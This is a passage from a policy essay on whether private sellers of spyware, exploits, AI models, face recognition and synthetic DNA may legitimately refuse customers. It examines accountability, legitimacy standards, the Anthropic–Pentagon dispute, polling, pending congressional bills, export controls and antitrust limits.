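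A seller can lose more from a damaged reputation than it gains from a single sale, but only if outsiders learn of the misuse. Feldstein and Kot wrote in 2023 that the US blacklisting had driven NSO to the verge of bankruptcy, a far larger loss than any one customer could cause. That gave other spyware companies good reason to choose their customers more carefully or to hide them better, which is cheaper.

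Staff can add to the pressure, as they did at Microsoft, but they need to know who the customer is. Someone who works for an exploit broker may never learn which government uses the exploit. Employers can also fire staff who object, as Google and Amazon did.

Investors don't reliably favor caution. The Atlantic Council counted 31 US investors in spyware companies in its 2025 dataset, 20 of them new. In early 2025, the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Saito Tech, the spyware company formerly called Candiru, although it had been on the US Entity List since 2021. But some Microsoft shareholders pressed the company to improve its human rights checks.

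A seller also depends on its home government for licenses, contracts and protection abroad. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists NSO and Paragon among six spyware companies that have reportedly hired lobbyists in Washington and Europe. This dependence helps explain why so many sellers choose customers according to their government's alliances. It also makes their own government the hardest customer to refuse. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and lost its military work. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 to everyone but held it back when the US government asked.

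## Who answers for the choice: accountability and legitimacy

NSO is accountable to Israel's Defense Ministry, which can refuse to license its sales, but not to the people its customers are most likely to hurt. A journalist whose phone a customer later hacks, for example, has no power to block the sale.

A seller is accountable if somebody can make it explain its choices and repair the damage they do. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, break accountability down into standards for the decision-maker to meet, information that lets others check its performance, and the ability to penalize it when it falls short. They warn that accountability to the wrong people can preserve an institution's faults. The World Bank, for example, traditionally answered to its biggest donor countries, and this did not guarantee any real say to the people affected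 by its rules.

Legitimacy here means the right to rule, which includes the right to make rules for other people and penalize those who break them. A seller could explain every refusal and compensate every victim without having that right. Most sellers don't need it, because a shop that turns away one customer isn't ruling anyone. The question of legitimacy becomes serious when a refusal works as de facto law.

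### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. At one point he writes a code but keeps it secret, so his subjects can't know the rules he judges them by. Each failure corresponds to a requirement that rules must meet to count as law. *Declaring Law*, an article on Fuller's debate with the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart, lists all eight.

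| Rules must be | Published usage policy (Anthropic's or Microsoft's) | Unpublished vetting decision (a spyware company's refusal of a ministry) | Unpublished government list (the US trusted partners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Mostly met, though some states get special terms | Failed: it settles one case | Failed: it names particular organizations |
| Public | Met, except for privately negotiated terms | Failed | Failed |
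| Prospective | Mostly met | Failed: the buyer learns the standard afterward, if at all | Failed: organizations could not know the criteria beforehand |
| Clear | Partly met: "control" and "mass surveillance" are open to dispute | Failed: the buyer has no text to read | Failed: the names may be clear, but the criteria are not |
| Free of contradictions | Mostly met | Unknown | Unknown |
| Possible to obey | Mostly met | Unknown | Failed: outsiders don't know how to qualify |
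| Stable | Weak: the seller can rewrite it at will | Unknown | Doubtful: officials could change the June list "at any time" |
| Applied as declared | Doubtful: outsiders see few decisions | Unknown | Doubtful: OpenAI waited for approval under a "voluntary" program |

Fuller thought that rules that completely fail any one of his requirements are not law, but that partial failures are normal. The published policies do not completely fail any requirement. They are probably weakest in how sellers apply them, as Microsoft's late enforcement against Unit 8200 suggests.

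A single decision or a list of names isn't general, but it can rest on rules that anyone can look up, as court judgments and driving licenses do. A ministry that NSO turns down at least knows the scoring method, though not whether its country was on the excluded list. The US government could likewise publish its criteria while keeping its partners' names secret, which would remove most of the failures.

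Meeting Fuller's requirements would not give a company the right to make the rules. The requirements concern the form of rules, not who writes them, and philosophers still dispute whether they have any moral weight. Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer on that question. Fuller's list also leaves out the right to a hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* includes procedural principles in the rule of law, and sellers do worst on these.

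### What refused buyers and targets can do

A buyer a seller has never accepted has no contract to sue on. Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, rarely helps, because a seller generally has no duty to sell to strangers beyond what competition and discrimination law require. Eichensehr (2019) points out in *Digital Switzerlands* that the US laws that make agencies publish draft rules for comment and release records on request don't apply to private companies. A clinic that OpenAI rejects for Daybreak therefore can't use those laws to demand its file or have a judge review the decision. Human rights complaints channels are meant for people a business has harmed, and a rejected applicant would usually struggle to describe the refusal as an abuse.

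The buyer has more options when a government acts formally, because there is a decision to challenge in court, as Legion LegalTech and Anthropic both did. If the government instead makes an informal request to a company, the buyer has no such decision to challenge.

The people an accepted buyer targets aren't parties to the contract either, so they usually can't enforce its limits. They can sue the seller in tort, but the results so far are discouraging. WhatsApp won damages from NSO, but a trial court has twice dismissed the El Faro journalists' case. To sue, victims also have to know they were targeted. Eichensehr notes that people who sue over US government surveillance often fail because they can't show they were targeted. Spyware targets have much the same problem until WhatsApp sends a warning or a laboratory finds traces on the phone.

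A target can complain to the seller, or to one of the offices that governments run under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Those offices mediate and make recommendations but can't order anyone to pay. A target might also ask a court in the seller's country to review the export license under administrative law, but would first have to find out that the license existed.

None of these remedies does much without information from the seller. In December 2025 a human rights group invited NSO to answer due diligence questions that the group had written for investors. NSO answered none of them and replied that investors should also consider the public interest in protecting lives, according to the Business & Human Rights Centre's *NSO Group responded to investor guide on high-risk technologies*.

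The wider public has the fewest remedies. Suppose a developer refuses a water company early access to a model, and a criminal later uses a similar model to cut off a town's water. The townspeople had no contract with the developer, and it would be very hard for them to prove in a tort case that the refusal caused the attack. They can press their own legislature for better rules, but that option doesn't help people abroad, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded.

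Eichensehr hoped that technology companies might treat foreigners better than governments do, because their users live all over the world and can leave. She thought a company could not get away with protecting only Americans. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon protected only Americans from mass surveillance, yet the company gained users. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that a boycott of OpenAI during the dispute helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Foreigners under surveillance may be unable to put pressure on a company by leaving, because they may never have been its customers.

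### The case for private refusal

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, starts from companies' ordinary freedom to choose whom they deal with and on what terms. Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may find another vendor, so "neither side gets to conscript the other." Conscience matters as well as property, because engineers who think a surveillance system will be abused have good reason not to want to build it. A government that could force them to build it would have very broad power over private work.

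Refusals may also protect the public from its own government. Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes how companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook resist government demands for data by insisting on formal procedure, going to court, campaigning for legal limits, and designing products that make surveillance harder. Rozenshtein thinks companies can strengthen democratic control when they mobilize public opinion or bring Congress and the courts into decisions the executive would otherwise make alone, but that they weaken it when they redesign a product so that the government can't use powers the law gives it.

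Applied to AI, that distinction makes Anthropic's public arguments and lawsuit easier to defend than training a model to refuse lawful requests. OpenAI's safety software would raise the same difficulty if it ever blocked something that the law and the contract permit.

Eichensehr took her title from a 2017 speech in which Brad Smith of Microsoft urged technology companies to become a "Digital Switzerland". The phrase suggests that the companies are neutral and on a par with governments, though Smith told employees in 2025 that Microsoft was not a government or a country. She compares the companies' role to American federalism, in which James Madison expected the state and federal governments to check each other for the people's benefit. Technology companies are well placed to check governments because they know about secret demands for data, can afford good lawyers, and usually have standing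 to sue when their users don't.

Sellers are often not neutral in choosing customers, though. Exploit brokers choose buyers by political alliance, and Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies partly because they might help hostile militaries. Companies also usually comply when governments request user data. *Developments in the Law* (2018) reports that in one six-month period, Google received 16,823 such requests and Twitter received 2,111, and each company produced at least some information for about 80% of them. The companies cooperated far more often than they refused, but many of the requests were probably proper, so the figure doesn't show that they gave in too easily.

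A contract is also a weak way to check a government. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, explains that a federal contractor in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon reportedly bought much of its AI through agreements that have no standard dispute procedure unless the parties write one in. Ending the contract may not stop the government from using the product either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop.

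Unlike most critics of secret programs, a supplier may already be inside them. *Secrecy Surrogates* argues that technology companies can challenge classified operations without revealing secrets. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to challenge Pentagon operations this way, but Anthropic says it could not see what the military did with Claude.

### The case against it

Defense Secretary Hegseth complained of "ideological constraints" in commercial AI and thought the government, not the vendor, should decide which military uses are lawful, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." An op-ed on the Fox News website argued that America "cannot subcontract the high ground" and that no executive in Beijing refuses the Chinese military.

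Rozenshtein defends Anthropic's right to refuse but shares part of this objection. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. He also asks readers to imagine an AI company refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a different president in 2029. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would dislike that one, but freedom of contract protects both.

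The best reply to the F-35 comparison is Amodei's point, which Rozenshtein accepts, that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. If "all lawful purposes" includes uses that legislators never considered, the government can't claim that voters have approved them.

Critics also distinguish the Pentagon's principle from its conduct. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, thought the department had a legitimate principle and "a terrible strategy for enforcing it". Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, called Hegseth's announcement "a power play aimed at destroying the company". A government that just changes suppliers is in a much stronger position than one that tries to drive away the supplier's other customers.

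The objection matters less if a refusal doesn't bind the government. Rozenshtein predicted in February that the Pentagon would turn to another supplier, and it did. So Anthropic's executives did not set military policy, but they also did little to check the executive branch, which is a problem for their defenders.

Concentrated market power is a bigger problem for ordinary buyers than for armies. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Pentagon weakens the effect of each company's usage policy by using several suppliers. A regional hospital can't make developers compete for its business, and if two or three of them refuse it, it may have to wait for an open model. Eichensehr makes a similar point about smartphones: a customer can avoid Apple, but giving up both iOS and Android probably means going back to a flip phone.

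Companies can also change their rules whenever they like. Google removed its ban on AI for weapons in 2025 without asking its users. Facebook let users vote on some policies in 2009, but few took part and the company soon stopped holding votes. OpenAI revised its Pentagon surveillance clause within days, after a boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Tillipman objects that public backlash, not any formal review, produced the change. The new clause was better, but the public might want a worse one next time.

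Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, doubt that either side acts for the public. The Pentagon wants to fight as effectively as possible, Anthropic wants customers to trust it, and both aims are reasonable. They conclude that people who object to AI surveillance or autonomous weapons should seek new legal limits. The Fox News op-ed sides with the government but also calls on Congress to draw "bright lines". The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) adds that the governance gaps existed before this administration and will outlast the dispute.

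### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without a worldwide electorate to control them. Sellers of dual-use capabilities are in a similar position, although states did not create them by treaty. Keohane later adapted the standard to places without strong governments or genuine democratic publics, so applying it to companies is a fairly small extension.

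Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a legitimate institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and must not persist in violating the most basic human rights. It should do more good than any feasible alternative, follow its own declared procedures, and let outsiders challenge its goals as well as its performance. Most of these criteria are matters of degree, and the standard does not require democracy or perfect justice.

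By the standard of consent, the government's list has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a company's because an elected president stands behind it. NSO has Israel's consent but lost Washington's when the Commerce Department blacklisted it. However, one democracy's objection doesn't settle whether an institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a state that opposes an institution because the institution restrains the state from waging an unjust war. Similarly, the Pentagon's hostility to Anthropic's limits is weak evidence against them because the Pentagon was the customer they restrained.

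NSO does badly on human rights because its customers have repeatedly attacked journalists and activists. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have better records, but the standard is whether abuses persist, and sellers that can't see what their military customers do can't answer that with confidence.

Private rules do better on the test of comparative benefit than their critics might expect, because Buchanan and Keohane count only alternatives that are feasible without excessive transition costs. A statute binding every seller would usually be better, since a refused buyer could not simply go to the next one, but no such statute yet covers most of these sales. Anthropic's early vetting for Mythos probably did some good, since the first partners found thousands of serious flaws. This argument gives a company only a provisional claim to set the rule, and that claim weakens as soon as a legislature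 produces a workable alternative.

Integrity, meaning that an institution does what it professes to do, is a problem for nearly everyone. NSO's denials about operating Pegasus, Google's assurances about Nimbus and the White House's description of its program as voluntary fit the evidence poorly. Anthropic asked the government for a fair legal process, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets refused applicants appeal. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its conditions for borrowers with powerful patrons. Sellers that write special terms for their largest government customers are open to the same criticism.

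The last test, openness to challenge, separates the cases most clearly. Under this test, an institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. NSO gave grounds for that presumption when it stopped publishing its refusals, as did the US government by keeping its framework secret. Anthropic and OpenAI publish criteria that outsiders can criticize, but not the refusal rates that would show how they apply those criteria. Microsoft published very little of what its lawyers found.

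Outside investigators, such as Citizen Lab and the reporters who obtained Microsoft's documents, also restrain insiders at spyware and cloud companies who can't be sure what has already leaked. They have much less effect on exploit brokers, whose sales leave few traces that an outsider could find.

### What the public thinks

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. Polls can measure only the belief. On February 25, 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the technology think tank ITIF. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict how their technology is used, and 29% would require them to give the military full access. The question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which most respondents disliked,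 so its wording may have raised support for letting companies set limits.

Voters were more divided when asked a more neutral question. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters in March what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% sided with the military. When the pollsters described the actual dispute and named Hegseth, responses split along party lines, with Democrats backing Anthropic by 78% to 4% and Republicans backing Hegseth by 62% to 14%. A poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress found that 53% of voters opposed letting the government compel unrestricted military access.

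These opinions may not be firm, since 56% of respondents in ITIF's survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Supporting a company's right to refuse also did not mean trusting the company. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% of respondents chose AI companies, and another 14% chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, but 25% weren't sure.

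By the fall, most Americans wanted somebody other than the companies to set standards. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though few thought either party was better at handling AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

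## When private rules have become legislation, and when they have not

Some sellers have asked for legislation. On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later, Amazon banned police from using its service, Rekognition, for one year, which it hoped would give Congress time to set rules. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

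### Face recognition after the pauses

More than five years later, Congress still had not passed such a law, but some states had acted. Washington State passed a law in March 2020, just before the pauses, that generally requires a warrant for ongoing tracking. Its sponsor, a state senator, also worked for Microsoft, which supported the bill. In 2021 Maine barred most government use and let police request searches only for serious crimes. That same year Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval, and in 2022 it allowed them to use the technology under conditions. By early 2025 about fifteen states had some limit on police use.

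The European Union went further in its AI Act. Since February 2025, police there may not use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. They generally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The act also bans building face databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. It allows searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk, and it doesn't cover systems used only for national security.

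American police had other suppliers of face recognition throughout. NEC and Idemia were established sellers, while Amazon had few known police customers. Clearview AI sold searches of billions of photos it had copied from websites, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches. Clearview had shown no interest in restraining itself, but a 2008 Illinois privacy law did restrain it. To settle a lawsuit under that law, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to Illinois agencies.

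The pauses lasted, but they had gaps. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, though a Justice Department inventory later listed an early FBI project using Rekognition. Microsoft kept its ban and in 2024 extended it to its OpenAI service. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that included face matching, and it considered the work consistent with its promise. All three companies could claim to have kept their promises, but police could still buy the technology, and Congress was under little pressure to act.

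### DNA made to order

Companies that make DNA to order began checking orders before any law required it. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure. Software compares each ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If any part matches, a specialist decides whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The seller also checks the customer's identity and the delivery address. A university laboratory with a biosafety permit might get a fragment of a dangerous virus that the seller would refuse to send to a private address.

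These checks miss a lot. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. The software's makers then improved it, but some designs still got through. A careful company cannot stop a less careful one from filling an order, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

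US policy has mostly tried to influence sellers of synthetic DNA through their customers. The government's 2010 guidance was voluntary. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen, which left out anyone spending private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a law that would have the Commerce Department require sellers to screen. The 2027 defense bills contain a provision on synthetic DNA, but according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), it would only stop defense contractors from giving digital sequences to certain foreign entities.

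Britain also relies on voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, but it will bind sellers only if the European Parliament and member states adopt it. Sellers that already screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because competitors that skip the checks save money and ship sooner.

### Anthropic's two limits in Congress

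The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted bills within weeks. In March 2026, Senate Democrats were drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. They hoped to attach the limits to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defense policy bill.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17. It would forbid the Defense Department to track or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from, including data the government buys, which was Amodei's main worry. It would also protect foreigners living in the country, whom Anthropic's limit left out. Its limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision",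 but the defense secretary could waive this for a year at a time if extraordinary circumstances required it and the weapon made no more errors than trained people. The error-rate condition fits Amodei's objection, which was mainly about reliability.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is far more detailed. It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". A weapon would have to keep to a set area, period and group of targets. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could not choose new targets. The military would generally need a warrant or court order to use AI to track someone's location in the United States.

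The HALO Act's surveillance bans do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that profiles people from purchased data is arguably such a system, so a government lawyer could use the exception to get around much of the ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to Anthropic's position. It would prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly took its wording from a milder bill by fellow Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill requires a manual override until AI weapons are about as reliable as crewed ones, according to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office.

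| Text | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Slotkin's bill | Appropriate human judgment and supervision, with waivers | No tracking or profiling without an individual legal basis |
| HALO Act | A named commander controls the use of force | Usually a warrant or court order to track location, with broad exceptions |
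| Senate committee's NDAA | Appropriate human judgment, with a way to intervene | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people in the US |
| House committee's NDAA | The Pentagon updates its own policy within a year | No ban among the AI provisions Field lists |

The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed wording, which suggests that some limits have support in both parties. But the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its surveillance ban is less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text also doesn't mention the Pentagon's existing procedure for waiving its review of autonomous weapons, so Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think it is unclear whether the procedure would survive.

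The House committee's text leaves much more to the Pentagon, requiring it to preserve human responsibility for the use of force but letting it write the details. On June 5 Trump had separately ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. A law that requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy is only as strict as the policy's latest version. Slotkin's bill avoids this problem by specifying the version dated January 25, 2023.

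The House text does cover AI that recommends targets to people, which Anthropic's two limits did not. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the Pentagon had used such systems extensively to plan strikes in Iran. An officer who approves targets without understanding how the software chose them satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but may add little protection. Three House members from both parties proposed a more practical check in July. For the first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

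None of this was law by late October. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defense bill in July because of the war in Iran. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but planned to attach a disputed voting bill before sending it to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

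If Congress does include the limits, they would apply whichever company's model the Pentagon used, so it could not avoid them by switching suppliers. Enforcement would be weaker. The HALO Act would require the secretary to stop using weapons he can't certify as compliant and to report to Congress. Neither his certification nor the waivers in Slotkin's bill would need a judge's approval, and neither bill gives people the military spies on a new right to sue.

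### Export rules for hacking tools

Spyware and exploits have been subject to export rules for longer. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It is not a treaty and binds no company. Each member decides how to write the list into its own law and whether to approve each sale. Israel is not a member but follows the list.

In 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defenses to take data or change how it runs. The entry covers systems that create, deliver or control such software, plus the technology for developing it. It doesn't cover the software itself, partly so that people whose computers are infected don't need a license to send a sample abroad.

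Security researchers objected that the wording still covered ordinary work, such as explaining a flaw to a foreign software maker. The United States proposed strict rules in 2015 and withdrew them after an outcry. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. Published information and basic scientific research were already exempt. The United States put the controls into effect in 2022. An exception lets companies export many security tools without a license, though it is narrower for certain governments. Members must agree unanimously to change the list, so Russia, as a member, can block an update aimed at its own suppliers.

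The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is binding law for exporters in every member state. It requires licenses for items on the Wassenaar list and can also cover unlisted surveillance tools. If an exporter learns through its own checks that such a tool is meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a license. Member states set the penalties. But the regulation mainly covers exports from the EU, so a spyware company in Cyprus usually doesn't need a license under it to sell to the Italian police.

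The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024, also tries to influence governments as buyers. In April 2025, more than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice, under which they should control exports, buy only from responsible companies, oversee their own agencies' hacking and help victims. A state that ignores the code faces no penalty. The organizers later consulted on guidance for the industry. Such guidance would bind a seller only if a government wrote it into a law, a license or a purchasing contract. Purchasing contracts are probably the most promising of these, since a spyware company would have to meet their conditions to sell to the code's supporters.

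### What legislation can and cannot fix

The clearest advantage of a statute is that it binds every seller in its territory, including careless ones. A statute must also state its criteria publicly, and courts can interpret them. An executive order, such as Biden's on spyware, is weaker because a later president can revoke it.

Legislatures are slow, though. Wassenaar's members took four years to fix the wording that worried researchers, while Anthropic took six months to expand its hacking program from a few dozen organizations to open applications. A law that named particular models or test scores would soon be out of date, so legislators usually have to set general duties and let a regulator update the details.

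Lawmakers also tend to exempt the customers who can do the most harm. The EU's AI Act leaves out national security, and the HALO Act leaves out cyberspace capabilities. Some of these exemptions are reasonable, since an army can't publish its methods. But when the state is the buyer, it may write the rule, interpret it in secret and investigate its own breaches. So even under a good statute, a private seller's refusal can be useful because it comes from outside the government.

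### Combining public rules and private checks

Governments can set the criteria and leave the checking to sellers, as American gun law does. A dealer needs a federal license and must have most buyers checked against government records. Congress has defined who may not buy, and a refused buyer can appeal to the FBI and then go to court. A dealer who ignores the rules can lose the license or go to prison. In many states, however, sellers who are not dealers don't have to run the check, so some refused buyers can buy a gun from them.

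A similar system could cover the strongest hacking models. The law would list acceptable evidence, such as a record of professional security testing, and each developer would check applicants against that list. A small firm that OpenAI rejected for Daybreak could then ask an independent body to review the decision, which it can't do now. This would work less well for spyware, because a seller can't look up whether a ministry will hack journalists in the future the way it could look up a criminal conviction. Legally required checks can also become routine paperwork, as they seem to have at many banks.

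Licensing each sale gives the state more control. Israel licenses NSO's sales this way, but its approvals reflect its own interests as well as the buyer's conduct. Licensing the seller instead would let a regulator judge the seller's whole record, including how often it cut off customers who broke the rules. The regulator would need access to the seller's files and evidence from people outside the company to avoid relying on the seller's word.

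A lighter option is an independent audit. The seller would keep its own rules, and an auditor would examine a sample of accepted and refused applications. The auditor would then report publicly on whether the seller had followed its rules, and customers' names could stay secret. This would answer some of the questions that remain open because NSO's figures are missing and the AI developers don't publish their refusal rates. But an auditor whom the seller chooses and pays has reason to be lenient, so a regulator should choose the auditor or at least set the auditing standards. An audit also can't show whether the rules themselves are good.

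### When rivals agree on whom to refuse

Sellers that try to get the benefits of a statute by agreeing to refuse the same buyers run a serious antitrust risk in the United States. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of fashion designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their dresses. The guild ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. The Court called it an "extra-governmental agency" and held that its aim of stopping copying did not excuse the boycott.

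Safety is not a reliable defense either. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous. Courts allow many industry standards, and a joint refusal to sell is not always illegal. But an agreement among the three leading AI developers to refuse to sell to a particular company, especially a competitor, would be very hard to defend.

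Rivals face less legal risk if they agree on how to check customers and each then decides alone whom to accept. The DNA companies' common procedure is closer to this. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. A statute that required every seller to refuse certain buyers would largely remove the risk, because sellers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement.
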